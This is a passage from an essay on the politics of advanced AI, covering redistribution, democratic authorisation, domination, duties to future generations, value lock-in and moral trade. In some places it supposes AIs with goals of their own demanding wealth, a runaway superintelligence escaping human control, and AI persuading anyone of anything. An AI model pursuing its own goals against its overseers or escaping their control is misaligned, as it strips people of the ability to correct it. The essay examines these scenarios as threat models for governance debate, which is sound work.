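Government transfers may have to be far larger than they are now. About 60% of an economy's income goes to workers as wages, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. If AI shifted most of that to the owners of machines, the government would have to replace most people's main source of income. It would also decide how much influence they had over what gets made, because people without money have no say in a market.

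Goldstein and Salib expect voters to insist on this because voters do not want to starve. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib doubt predictions that humans will gradually lose influence over an automated economy. Their confidence is reasonable if millions lose their jobs at once. But Imas told Patel that one of the worst possibilities is that job losses come slowly. Telephone companies took about twenty years to replace their operators after 1920, and the operators ended up in worse-paid work. Governments spent quickly during the Covid pandemic because it was an obvious emergency, but a slow decline in pay is not one. Imas also said that his and Trammell's models of the AI economy contain no politics.

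### If the rich no longer need anyone

A larger danger is that voters will lose the power to insist. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how AI could destroy democracy without anyone planning it, though he presents this as an unlikely worst case.

At first, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from ordinary regulations. The companies use their advantages to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other firms. They also gain power over their customers, because a business that has dismissed its staff and reorganised itself around an AI model cannot easily leave when the price goes up. Workers without jobs pay no income tax, so the government comes to depend on the AI companies for revenue and has to bargain with them over how to spend it.

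The next stage could happen even if there were many AI companies. Carvalho uses the same work by Acemoglu and Robinson that Goldstein and Salib do, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. European elites shared power because workers could strike or revolt, and because factories could not run without workers. Machines that did the work and policed the streets would remove both reasons. He cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology reduced unrest.

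The rich might also become harder to tax. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its own shopping. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its houses, it would have no transactions to tax. A government could still tax the land and the factory if it could enforce collection.

Goldstein and Salib reply to several of these points. They argue that if a single company owned all the AI, a majority could easily vote to seize it or regulate it heavily. New technology might also put powerful weapons in ordinary people's hands, which would give leaders more reason to keep them content. AIs with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth, as workers once did. Carvalho himself thinks companies would have less power if advanced AI turned out to be cheap to build. He considered this more likely after the Chinese company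 DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025.

The reply about seizing the company is not very convincing. A parliament can pass the law, but it needs officials and police to enforce it, and in the worst case the company's own machines would do those jobs. Goldstein and Salib similarly conceded in their interview that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need a human coalition. In the earlier example, a leader who needed only ten people could pay each of them £10 million. Selectorate theory, their main reason to expect good government, would then predict bad government.

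If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy the election, because AIs are cheap to copy and their makers can shape their opinions. Proposed constitutional safeguards include denying the vote to AIs that merely serve an owner and capping the total share of votes that AIs can cast.

Carvalho wants to act earlier, while companies and rulers still need people. He would have regulators consider how much of the economy one person controls, as well as prices. Someone who buys 51% of a firm can use it to buy 51% of other firms, which can then do the same. In his example, $90 billion can control companies worth $300 billion. He would also choose some legislators by lot, to reduce rich donors' influence over who sits in parliament. Goldstein and Salib could accept most of this, since they already support breaking up companies that become too powerful. They disagree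 with Carvalho mainly about how long a democracy can safely wait to see whether it has a problem.

### Transfers that stop at the border

Even if democracy survives in the countries that build advanced AI, most of the world's people will not be able to vote there. They would have to depend on transfers between countries, and no institution makes these on anything like the necessary scale.

Foreign aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries. It came to $174.3 billion, which is 0.26% of the donors' national income, or about $25 for each of the nearly 7 billion people in developing countries. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, now gives the least of the 34 main donors relative to its economy, the German broadcaster DW reports.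 Rich countries spend roughly a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes at home. Even the European Union, which redistributes between its members by treaty, has a budget of only about 1% of their combined income.

Poorer countries could try to tax AI companies themselves. Suppose a call centre in Manila replaces its staff with an American AI system. The Philippine government loses the workers' income tax and tries to tax the AI company's local profits. But as Carvalho explains, the company can put its patents and software in a tax haven and charge its local branch for using them, so the branch reports little profit. He thinks other democracies should build their own AI systems, much as Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, but most developing countries could not afford to.

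Goldstein and Salib don't discuss present-day transfers between countries, but they could reply that people in Manila would benefit from cheaper goods and better medicines wherever the inventors lived. They could add that growth would make a small share of income worth much more. If the donor economies became a hundred times larger and still gave 0.26% of their income, their aid would equal about a quarter of their total income today, which could end extreme poverty.

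The recipients would still have very little influence over which technologies got built, because their share of the world's spending would be tiny. They also could not count on the money. The five largest donors all cut their aid in 2025. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the same problem, in which the rich can stop paying whenever they like, and people in Manila do not have the vote that is supposed to solve it. Goldstein and Salib imagine many levels of government, in which even distant planets accept some common rules. But they expect the rules to be weakest at the widest level, where any redistribution between planets would have to happen.

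Goldstein and Salib's best reply is that no other system has done better. They claim only that markets and democracy have the best prospects of any available institutions, and say these would still be the right choice if they achieved only a tenth of what is physically possible, as long as the alternatives achieved less. Central planners have not been noticeably more generous to foreigners. A call-centre worker in Manila might accept all of this, and agree that she will probably be better off in the end, but still ask what gave American investors and voters the right to decide for her.

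## The case that the people affected must authorise the decision

The call-centre worker in Manila has a complaint that does not depend on whether AI makes her richer or poorer. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Some choices of technology bind everyone, because they change the conditions in which all people live.
2. Nobody can opt out of such a choice by refusing to buy the product.
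3. Anyone who makes a binding choice for people who cannot opt out needs their authorisation.
4. A sale authorises nothing on behalf of third parties, because a buyer and a seller can agree only for themselves.
5. So buying, selling and investing cannot give anyone the right to make these choices.

The conclusion can be true even if the technology is harmless and people would have voted for it if asked. The argument doesn't settle what would count as authorisation, which could be a referendum, an act of parliament or a treaty.

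Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Mises would reject the claim about sales, since he thought customers elected producers by buying from them. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, doubts that ordinary AI products bind people who don't use them. Nozick denied that affecting someone's life, even deeply, is enough to require their permission. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that calls for broad public participation in AI do not answer any real demand for legitimacy and overlap with what governments already do.

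The argument's weakest point is its use of the word "bind". A law binds people by giving them a duty, which the police enforce. The care machine in the earlier example gives nobody a duty, and it binds a care worker only in the sense that she loses her job whatever she does. Nearly everyone agrees that a law needs some authority behind it, but the argument works only if unavoidable effects need it too.

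### Affected or coerced?

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a town wants to dam a river, the farmers downstream have a claim to take part in the decision, even if they live in another country.

The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, and that this depends on who takes part in it. To avoid the circularity, he proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. As a second best, he suggested that countries compensate the outsiders they harm. A worldwide vote on superintelligence seems less absurd than one on Norwegian bus fares, because superintelligence could affect everyone.

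Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it, though. In Nozick's example, four men want to marry the same woman. Her decision matters a great deal to each of them, but the choice is hers. Most defenders of the principle accept exceptions like this, so the dispute is about which other decisions belong to particular people. An engineer's decision to make a better umbrella plausibly does. It is much harder to see why a company's shareholders would be entitled to decide the future of eight billion people.

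Some people also have more at stake in a decision than others. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A care worker who might lose her livelihood would then have more say over the care machine than an investor who might lose £50.

Under a rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, only the people a decision coerces get a say in it. Arash Abizadeh, a political philosopher, used a version of it in 2008 to argue that foreigners should have a say in a country's border controls, because armed guards enforce those controls against them too. David Miller objected that keeping people out of one country does not coerce them if they have other acceptable places to go.

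The all-subjected principle gives a say to people who are coerced. An AI company in California never threatens anyone in Manila, but the principle can still apply to its technology because markets depend on laws backed by force. In 1812, after English textile workers had smashed new knitting frames, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The owners of the frames had coerced nobody, but the law protecting the frames coerced the workers, few of whom could vote.

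Anyone who broke into an American data centre to shut it down could go to prison. American voters at least elect the people who write that law. The worker in Manila can vote on whether Philippine employers may replace their staff with AI, but not on whether an American company may build that AI. So the narrower principle gives her a say in much less than the all-affected principle does.

### Living at another's mercy

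Philip Pettit offers a different reason for requiring authorisation. He thinks a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. He calls this *domination*, and compares the person to a horse that goes where it likes only because its rider gives it free rein.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to superintelligence in 2023. Many AI researchers hope to build a superintelligence that is friendly to people, but Sparrow replies that people would then be like the pets of a kind owner. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out Sparrow's argument in steps. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices without our having any control over it, and that is enough for domination. We should therefore not want one to exist.

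Luck objects that the same reasoning implies we should not want God to exist, since God could also interfere in anyone's life and nobody could vote him out. Most people who want God to exist don't see this as a loss of freedom, so perhaps domination by something perfectly good isn't so bad.

Some atheists would accept the conclusion about God. But the comparison also assumes a lot about the machine. Luck borrows a conception of God on which God is good by nature and could not be otherwise, while a company that switches on a superintelligence has only its own test results as evidence that the machine is good. A few companies are also deciding whether to create superintelligence, a decision that has no counterpart in the case of God.

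Pettit requires that people can effectively challenge those who hold power, through elections, courts and public argument. This is a weaker and more realistic demand than requiring everyone's consent before anyone may hold power. People can still contest a company's plan to build a superintelligence, by lobbying a legislator or suing the company. If they lost control of the finished machine, they could no longer contest anything it did, so their last chance to mount an effective challenge may come before it is built.

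### Steering without giving orders

The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought that markets could dominate people, even though domination seems to need someone who dominates. When the price of bread goes up, for example, a family has fewer choices, but nobody is in control. Hussain's book *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), which Arthur Ripstein and Nicholas Vrousalis edited after his death, treats markets as a form of government in which no one governs.

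One of his examples is a gym teacher who wants the class to run. He could order them to run, or set up a football match and give the winners better grades. A girl who thinks running is pointless can stand still, but then an opponent will attack her team's goal and she will have to chase him. Everyone runs about as far as the teacher wanted, though he never told anyone to run. Similarly, an employee who slows down will find that other people want her job.

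Bosses face competitive pressure too. If the head of an oil company refuses on moral grounds to drill a profitable well, the shareholders may replace him, or another company may drill it. Amodei describes much the same commercial pressure. Parents who selected embryos only because other parents did would be responding to competitive pressure as well.

Hussain objects that the market gets people to do these things without regard to what they think of the overall result. The market also makes the result hard to judge. He imagines car workers who notice that factory jobs are disappearing while hospitals are hiring. The workers would see the same wages and vacancies whether people were driving less and wanting more medical care, or foreign factories were undercutting them by polluting rivers.

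Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, is sympathetic but finds some of Hussain's comparisons misleading. Hussain also describes a scientist who opens and closes doors in a maze so that three mice keep bumping into one another. The mice don't care about meeting, so the scientist is using them for his own purpose. An efficient market, by contrast, efficiently satisfies the participants' own wants.

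This reply works well for ordinary goods but is weaker for inventions, which the theorem about efficient markets does not cover. Care workers whom the market steers out of their profession can't assume that it is steering everyone towards something they want.

*Patterns, Prices, and Powers* (Hodgson, 2025) raises the more basic difficulty that a large society needs economic rules but could never adopt any if each person had a veto. Courts and tax offices already operate without each person's agreement. Hodgson adds that someone who has to choose between being a poor artist and a rich banker still has a real choice, which is better than having an official make it for her. He is more worried about unequal wealth. A poet has no complaint if nobody likes her work, but she does if the only person with money to spend happens to dislike poetry.

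Hussain thought a market economy would be acceptable if it responded to all the values that matter, including fairness and the environment, and if people could see how it was justified and had good reason to trust it. He doubted that governments could achieve this by regulating companies from outside, as Goldstein and Salib would. He wanted changes inside companies, such as having workers' representatives oversee managers, rather than a veto for everyone. Those changes might have affected which products a care home buys, but they would not help the residents or people in other countries.

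Hussain's argument undermines the idea that a market is just people trading and that nobody has to justify it. Legislators wrote the rules on patents, companies and investment that make the AI industry possible, and they could have written different ones. But the argument does not prove that each technology needs a vote.

### Asking whether, as well as how

Companies often talk about "democratising" AI when they mean making it cheap and widely available. An article in New Global Politics argues that access is only a small part of democracy, which depends on a fair and equal way of making decisions together. Everyone could have access to AI without having any say in who runs the companies that provide it.

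In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI should be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete that, for a technology this important, such a process would start with the decision whether to build it. Anthropic has invited members of the public to suggest principles for Claude, but that consultation did not cover whether to build the technology. Lovely calls it little more than market research, since the company decides what to do with the answers.

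Lovely also points to a problem with timing. Amodei said in February 2026 that he would not yet give representative governments a role in writing Claude's principles, because legislation is slow, and he expects joint oversight by democratic governments to take years. But he has written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the public will get its say after the most important decision.

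Lovely is less convincing when he says that nobody would vote for AI if they had the chance. He may be right, but this is a forecast, and the argument from authorisation doesn't depend on it. If a fair vote favoured building superintelligence, Lovely's objection about democracy would be much weaker, even if he still thought the voters had made a terrible mistake.

Anthropic's principles for Claude currently give Anthropic the most authority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that Anthropic ranks its own instructions above those of the businesses that use Claude, and theirs above those of individual users. When Claude is unsure, it is supposed to imagine how a thoughtful senior Anthropic employee would react. Anthropic also instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic wrote that rule too, and has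 said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document.

Abiri's main example is a dispute from February 2026, when the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, relying on its contract. Abiri admires the refusal but thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, so that they don't depend on one chief executive's courage. Yet the department, unlike the company, answered to an elected president. Anyone who sides with Anthropic must think either that elections had not authorised the department to make that demand, or that other things matter besides authorisation.

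Companies also choose what they are trying to build. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such definitions look technical but depend on opinions about what is worth doing. Suleyman's test would not measure the work of a daughter who looks after her elderly father at home unpaid. Companies may set their own targets, but the choice concerns everybody when they expect that reaching the target will transform everybody's life.

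The economist Maximilian Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, makes a similar point about AI already in use. An AI system is designed to maximise a measurable score, and someone has to choose what that score measures. Suppose an employer uses AI to reject job applicants who are likely to join a union. The applicants object to the software's purpose, however well it works. They aren't its customers, so they can't influence it by taking their money elsewhere.

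Kasy thinks the people who control the necessary data, computing power, expertise and energy choose these goals. Few organisations can afford enough of all four. He cites a formula from Google DeepMind researchers for how a language model's errors shrink as it grows. By that formula, halving the error due to a model's limited size requires a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the error due to limited data requires about 12 times as much text. Doing both requires roughly 90 times as much computing. Better methods can reduce these requirements, but the largest companies can use those methods too. Kasy's remedy is to give the people affected by AI systems a say in the systems' goals.

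Most of the people affected live outside the countries where the leading companies are based. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations started 166 initiatives to govern AI between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. Voters do not elect most of these organisations, and many of their rules are only recommendations.

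Two of the co-authors, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, have argued elsewhere that global governance of AI must be at least minimally democratic to be legitimate, and that much of it currently isn't. In their view, a committee of experts can get its authority without elections if a democratic body delegates a task to it, but no such body exists at the global level. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, say that Erman and Furendal explain more fully how to make AI governance democratic than why it should be.

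### What should a majority decide?

Masley calls himself a zealot for liberal democracy, but worries about what people do in its name. He imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. Masley distinguishes a democracy that lets people with different values live together from one that imposes the majority's values on everyone.

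Masley sees the second kind in campaigns against data centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, so it isn't true that nobody wants them. He thinks a product should still be on sale if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care. He also doubts that progressives would like a chatbot whose opinions matched the public's, because more Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable view of Jefferson Davis, who led the slave-owning Confederacy.

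Sharing power is hard even on a small scale. Google once announced an outside advisory board on AI ethics that included the head of a conservative think tank. Suleyman, whom Masley quotes, says protests against her ended the board within a week.

This is a strong case against voting on each product, or on what each chatbot should say. It is much weaker against the numbered argument, which concerns only choices that people cannot avoid, whereas a Catholic can ignore a mosque. Masley himself says that citizens should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and that the risk of extinction and the concentration of power in AI companies may justify intervention too. He and Lovely disagree partly about whether AI is more like the mosque or the weapons. A chatbot that helps with homework is more like the mosque, but the same company may be using the income from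 it to build something more like a nuclear weapon.

### Meetings or laws?

Himmelreich objects to the remedy of involving more people more directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that this would overlap with existing institutions and consume resources in a way that leads to injustice. For instance, a parent with two jobs has no time for evening consultations on algorithms, while a retired engineer may attend every one. He also thinks that broad participation would create its own moral blind spots and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

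A scandal in the Netherlands supports him. Using an algorithm, the authorities wrongly told tens of thousands of families to repay child benefits, pushing many into poverty. An elected government was in charge, so more authority would not have helped. The families needed officials who checked the results and listened to complaints. But the government eventually had to resign, whereas customers of a private company could not count on its leaders being forced out.

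Wielinga and Buijsman reply that there are reasons besides good results to give people a say. They want people to relate to each other as equals, and they think it is a form of domination for some to set the conditions of other people's lives without listening to them. They cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of each group. Letting the groups discuss and change the division made it seem fairer, even though 80% of them left it as it was, while explaining how the algorithm worked did not.

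The result is suggestive, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another explanation, which is that the groups may have tried some alternatives and found none better. People can also feel that a procedure is fair when it isn't, as Simmons's point about indoctrination shows. And a small group dividing up goods is very different from billions of people deciding about superintelligence.

*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rejects eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions. But Himmelreich's preference for laws and agencies over meetings fits the numbered argument, because voters can authorise a decision through the legislators they elect.

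His claim that institutions already exist is harder to assess. American voters could have elected a Congress that banned the development of superintelligence, and so far they have not. A defender of the companies could say that this amounts to permission, because voters have accepted the rule that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. This is a serious reply for most inventions, but it is less persuasive when legislators do not know what a company is building, or when the technology arrives faster than they can pass a law. Congress also cannot give permission on behalf of people in the Philippines.

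### Inventions that did go to a vote

Another common objection is that nobody voted on the steam engine, electricity or the internet. If such inventions needed authorisation, most of modern life would be illegitimate, which is hard to believe.

Parliaments and voters have decided whether particular technologies and projects could go ahead, and they haven't always refused. Railway companies in nineteenth-century Britain usually needed an act of Parliament for each line, partly because they had to force landowners to sell. In 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of less than 1% of the vote, not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. In 2016 Swiss voters approved a law that lets doctors test IVF embryos for serious hereditary diseases but does not let parents select for traits such as height.

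Most inventions arrived without a vote, but people could usually respond to them afterwards. After factories spread, for example, laws on working hours and child labour in effect decided which parts of the new technology society would accept. This process was often hard on the first people affected, and the later benefits do not show that the textile workers of 1812 were treated fairly. Still, because people could respond later, it was reasonable for a new kind of engine to go ahead without permission. Approval after the fact works only if people can still refuse, which they may be able to do with embryo selection but could not do with a runaway superintelligence.

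Refusing a technology binds people too. Suppose that voters in rich countries stopped an AI system that would have found a cure for malaria. Children in Malawi would die, and their parents would have had no more say than the call-centre worker in Manila. By the argument's own premises, a ban needs authorisation as much as a launch does, and no institution can give it on behalf of the whole world. Supporters of a ban can answer that people can lift a ban later but may never be able to undo a launch. That is a reason to wait while nobody has the authority to decide, though malaria patients would suffer from the delay. This answer also relies on the interests of people not yet born, who could not take part even in a perfectly fair world vote.

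## The case for protecting the choices of future people

People born in 2200 will have to live with the machines and genes that earlier generations leave them, but they have no money or votes today. Future people could also greatly outnumber the living. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) mentions a low estimate of ten thousand trillion if humanity stays on Earth, which is more than a million for each person alive now.

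### What a distant harm is worth today

Markets give future people some protection. An eighty-year-old landowner may plant oaks because a younger buyer will pay for the half-grown trees and can later sell them to someone younger. Each owner has a reason to look after the trees without caring about whoever cuts them down. But this works only for things that people can own and sell, and nobody can buy a world free of runaway superintelligence today and sell it to the people of 2200.

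Investors also *discount* the future, counting a cost or benefit for less the later it arrives. At 5% a year, a harm of $1 billion in 200 years counts as $1 billion ÷ 1.05²⁰⁰, or about $58,000, today. A company that reasoned this way would refuse to spend $60,000 to prevent it. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 1% a year, the same harm would count as about $137 million.

People have respectable reasons to discount future harms. Someone who invested $58,000 at 5% a year would have $1 billion after 200 years, which could compensate the victims. The victims may also be much richer than people are now, so a dollar may matter less to them. But nobody is setting up such a fund, and no fund could compensate people killed by a catastrophe. Discounting is hardest to defend when it treats lives as less important merely because they come later. At 5% a year, one death today would outweigh 17,000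 deaths 200 years from now.

Voters protect future people a little better than markets do, since many have grandchildren and will pay for a sea wall that outlasts their own lives. But politicians have to win the next election, and people living in 2200, like foreigners, can't vote them out.

Compound interest could also benefit future people. A foundation that cares as much about 2200 as about today will save while others spend. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether patient altruists might come to own much of the world this way. They caution that patient people may want something selfish or misguided, and may not have time to get rich before the most important decisions are made.

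Future people's preferences are also hard to predict, because today's inventions will help shape who those people are. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers could design digital minds that enjoy servitude. In a novel by Douglas Adams, breeders have produced an animal that wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of itself to diners. The animal's enthusiasm does not show that the breeders did the right thing. Likewise, if the makers of a technology also shape the tastes of later generations, those generations' approval does not show that the makers were right to build it.

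### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living. Few countries have gone that far, but most let later generations amend what they inherit. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. Such lock-in would take away later generations' power to change what they inherit. Dictators die, and their successors often change course, as Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin in 1956, whereas software does not age and its owners can copy it exactly.

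The timing of a decision affects its legitimacy. A parliament has the right to raise taxes partly because the next parliament can lower them. If it abolished elections, even by a large majority, it would be deciding for people who could never vote. Anyone who released a runaway superintelligence would be doing the same. The last generation able to choose would be choosing for everyone after it, and its only claim to do so would be that it was born earlier. It would probably also be wrong about something important. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might still be legal.

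Goldstein and Salib reply that lock-in depends more on institutions than on technology. Finnveden and his co-authors assume a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and no institution in history has had that. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent one from forming. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups with different values would want AI to enforce a permanent bargain between them, since contracts and laws already allow commitments of many different lengths.

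This is reassuring about lock-in by agreement, but less so about Carvalho's scenario, in which democracy collapses without anyone planning it, or about inventions that nobody can take back. Nuclear weapons, for example, can't be uninvented, even though no country dominates the world with them.

Goldstein and Salib also reply that markets would go on satisfying people's preferences even if moral progress stopped. They admit that this is less comforting to anyone who thinks friendship or art is valuable in itself. A market would also satisfy the preferences of the animal in Adams's novel that wants to be eaten.

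### The long reflection

If people are likely to get irreversible decisions wrong, they could postpone them. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then take its time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then act. Ord calls the middle stage the *long reflection*. MacAskill thinks spending many centuries on it would be worthwhile before settling other stars. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on a forum about doing good effectively, he had earlier suggested that it might take a million years.

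Goldstein and Salib worry that a long reflection would be illiberal. Free markets produce growth, and growth changes how people live. At 3% a year, the economy would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. If population and inequality stayed the same, someone who now earns £30,000 would earn about £11 million. People could not spend those two centuries preparing for radical change, because it would happen in the meantime. To prevent that change, governments would have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and the settlement of space.

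Growth makes irreversible actions cheaper, although supporters can answer that growth is not itself irreversible, since people could become 360 times richer and still leave other stars untouched. A project that costs 1% of world output today would cost less than 0.003% of it after 360-fold growth. Small countries could then afford what now takes a superpower, and somebody would have to monitor all of them.

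Goldstein and Salib also consider gentler versions. In one, liberal societies may already have been reflecting for centuries, since their citizens argue about values, but then it is unclear what the proposal adds. In another, a superintelligence could do the reflecting and fit millions of years of human thinking into an hour. If people hated its conclusions, governments could force them to obey, which would be illiberal. Otherwise the superintelligence would have to argue its case like anyone else, and might persuade nobody.

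The economist Robin Hanson, who has also proposed letting betting markets guide government policy, doubts that the pause would ever end. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever, causing the lock-in that the pause was meant to prevent.

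A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* replies that Hanson doesn't share the plan's goal of a future that is good by present values. That may be true, but the goal is awkward for anyone who wants future people to choose for themselves, because those people's values may differ from present ones.

Under the plan, humanity becomes safe first and settles its values later. Cremer and Kemp think this fails at the start because people cannot agree on which dangers to remove without knowing what they value. Nearly everyone wants to stop an asteroid, but people who hope to overcome the limits of human biology see slower technological progress as a danger, while many others see faster progress as one. Cremer and Kemp also question who "we" refers to in Ord's claim that once humanity is safe, "we will have time to think".

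### Bargaining instead of agreeing

People who will never agree can still make deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better as a result.

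People with opposing goals can still benefit from trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. Now suppose each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then see the two gifts together as equivalent to $500 for gun rights. She should still accept the deal if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

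A moral trade works when the parties trust each other and each prefers the trade to what would happen without it. Victoria can show Paul her receipts, but it is much harder to show that she would not have given the money anyway. Trade can also reward bad behaviour, since someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. As with ordinary trade, a deal can make things worse according to people who had no part in it. Ord expects the benefits to outweigh this harm if people of all moral views take part.

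MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the far future. They doubt that people will agree on what is valuable even with superintelligent advisers, because people who start with different intuitions may reason well and still reach very different conclusions. But people who disagree can often make a deal. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted if the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach.

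Groups can sometimes share the same resources, too. People who value only pleasure and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

The deal over galaxies works because the majority soon has enough. It fails if both sides value resources linearly and neither discounts the future. The hundredth galaxy is then worth as much to them as the first, and neither will give anything up to get its galaxies sooner. For example, two religions might own 50 galaxies each, and each might want to build as many temples as possible to its own god. Neither will give up a galaxy for less than a galaxy in return, so they may have nothing to exchange. If one of them cared only about its first ten galaxies, it could trade the other forty for something it wanted more.

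Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument treats the amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in rocket engines and the other in turning matter into computers, and they could swap their results. The expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year, so better engines would let both civilisations reach more galaxies and build more temples. Perhaps each would end up with 60 galaxies instead of 50. New inventions would also let them do more with what they had.

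So the two religions do have something to trade. But trade would not make either of them value the other's temples, and each would still think that half the galaxies had gone to waste. Goldstein and Salib have shown that both sides can get richer, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse asked whether the future would be close to the best possible.

Threats are a bigger problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless he hands over some of his galaxies. If he agrees, he loses resources to someone who has given him nothing. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Just a few such cases might ruin the bargain. If a galaxy of misery is 20 times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good, 5 miserable galaxies would outweigh 95 happy ones. A law against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone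 would agree to one or obey it.

What each party can demand also depends on what it would have if the talks failed. A group with 99 galaxies can turn down almost any offer from a group with one. Moral trade therefore has the same weakness as willingness to pay. Unborn people would have nothing to offer and would have to rely on others to bargain for them. The record of the rich is not very encouraging, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

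Voting would not necessarily be better for minorities. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, a majority could ban something that a minority values enormously, even if the majority barely cares about it.

### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to avoid choosing between moral views by asking what people with very different values should all care about more if superintelligence is coming. They group the answers under four headings.

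Under efficiency, they want safe AI that arrives soon enough for living people to benefit, without chaos or a reckless race. Under allocation, they want everyone exposed to the risk to share in the gains, including people such as a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk. They also want a small part of the new wealth to go to the many good causes that few people oppose except for their cost. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of its output could pay everyone then alive $40,000 a year.

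The population criteria would protect digital minds from mistreatment and stop people from creating so many of them that incomes collapse or elections become meaningless. Under the process criteria, decision-makers should be wise, understand the technology, be able to act quickly, and be willing to adapt old rules to new conditions.

Most people could accept much of this list, but it does not settle who may decide. Sharing the gains with the girl in Azerbaijan would compensate her for the risk, but it would not mean that she had agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues add that consent could become unreliable if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. They suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if she had her own qualified AI adviser.

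They also want a wise "agency" to govern the transition, which could be one person or many, but they don't say who should appoint it. An emergency might require a single world authority or intensive global surveillance, and later generations could find either very hard to remove.

Cremer and Kemp mainly object that a small and powerful group has been speaking for humanity. They argue that the most influential research on human extinction, including much of Bostrom's, assumes that the future should contain as much well-being as possible, in enormous numbers of technologically enhanced beings. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Most people would probably not put that in the same category as extinction. The researchers work mainly in Oxford, Cambridge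 and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of their work.

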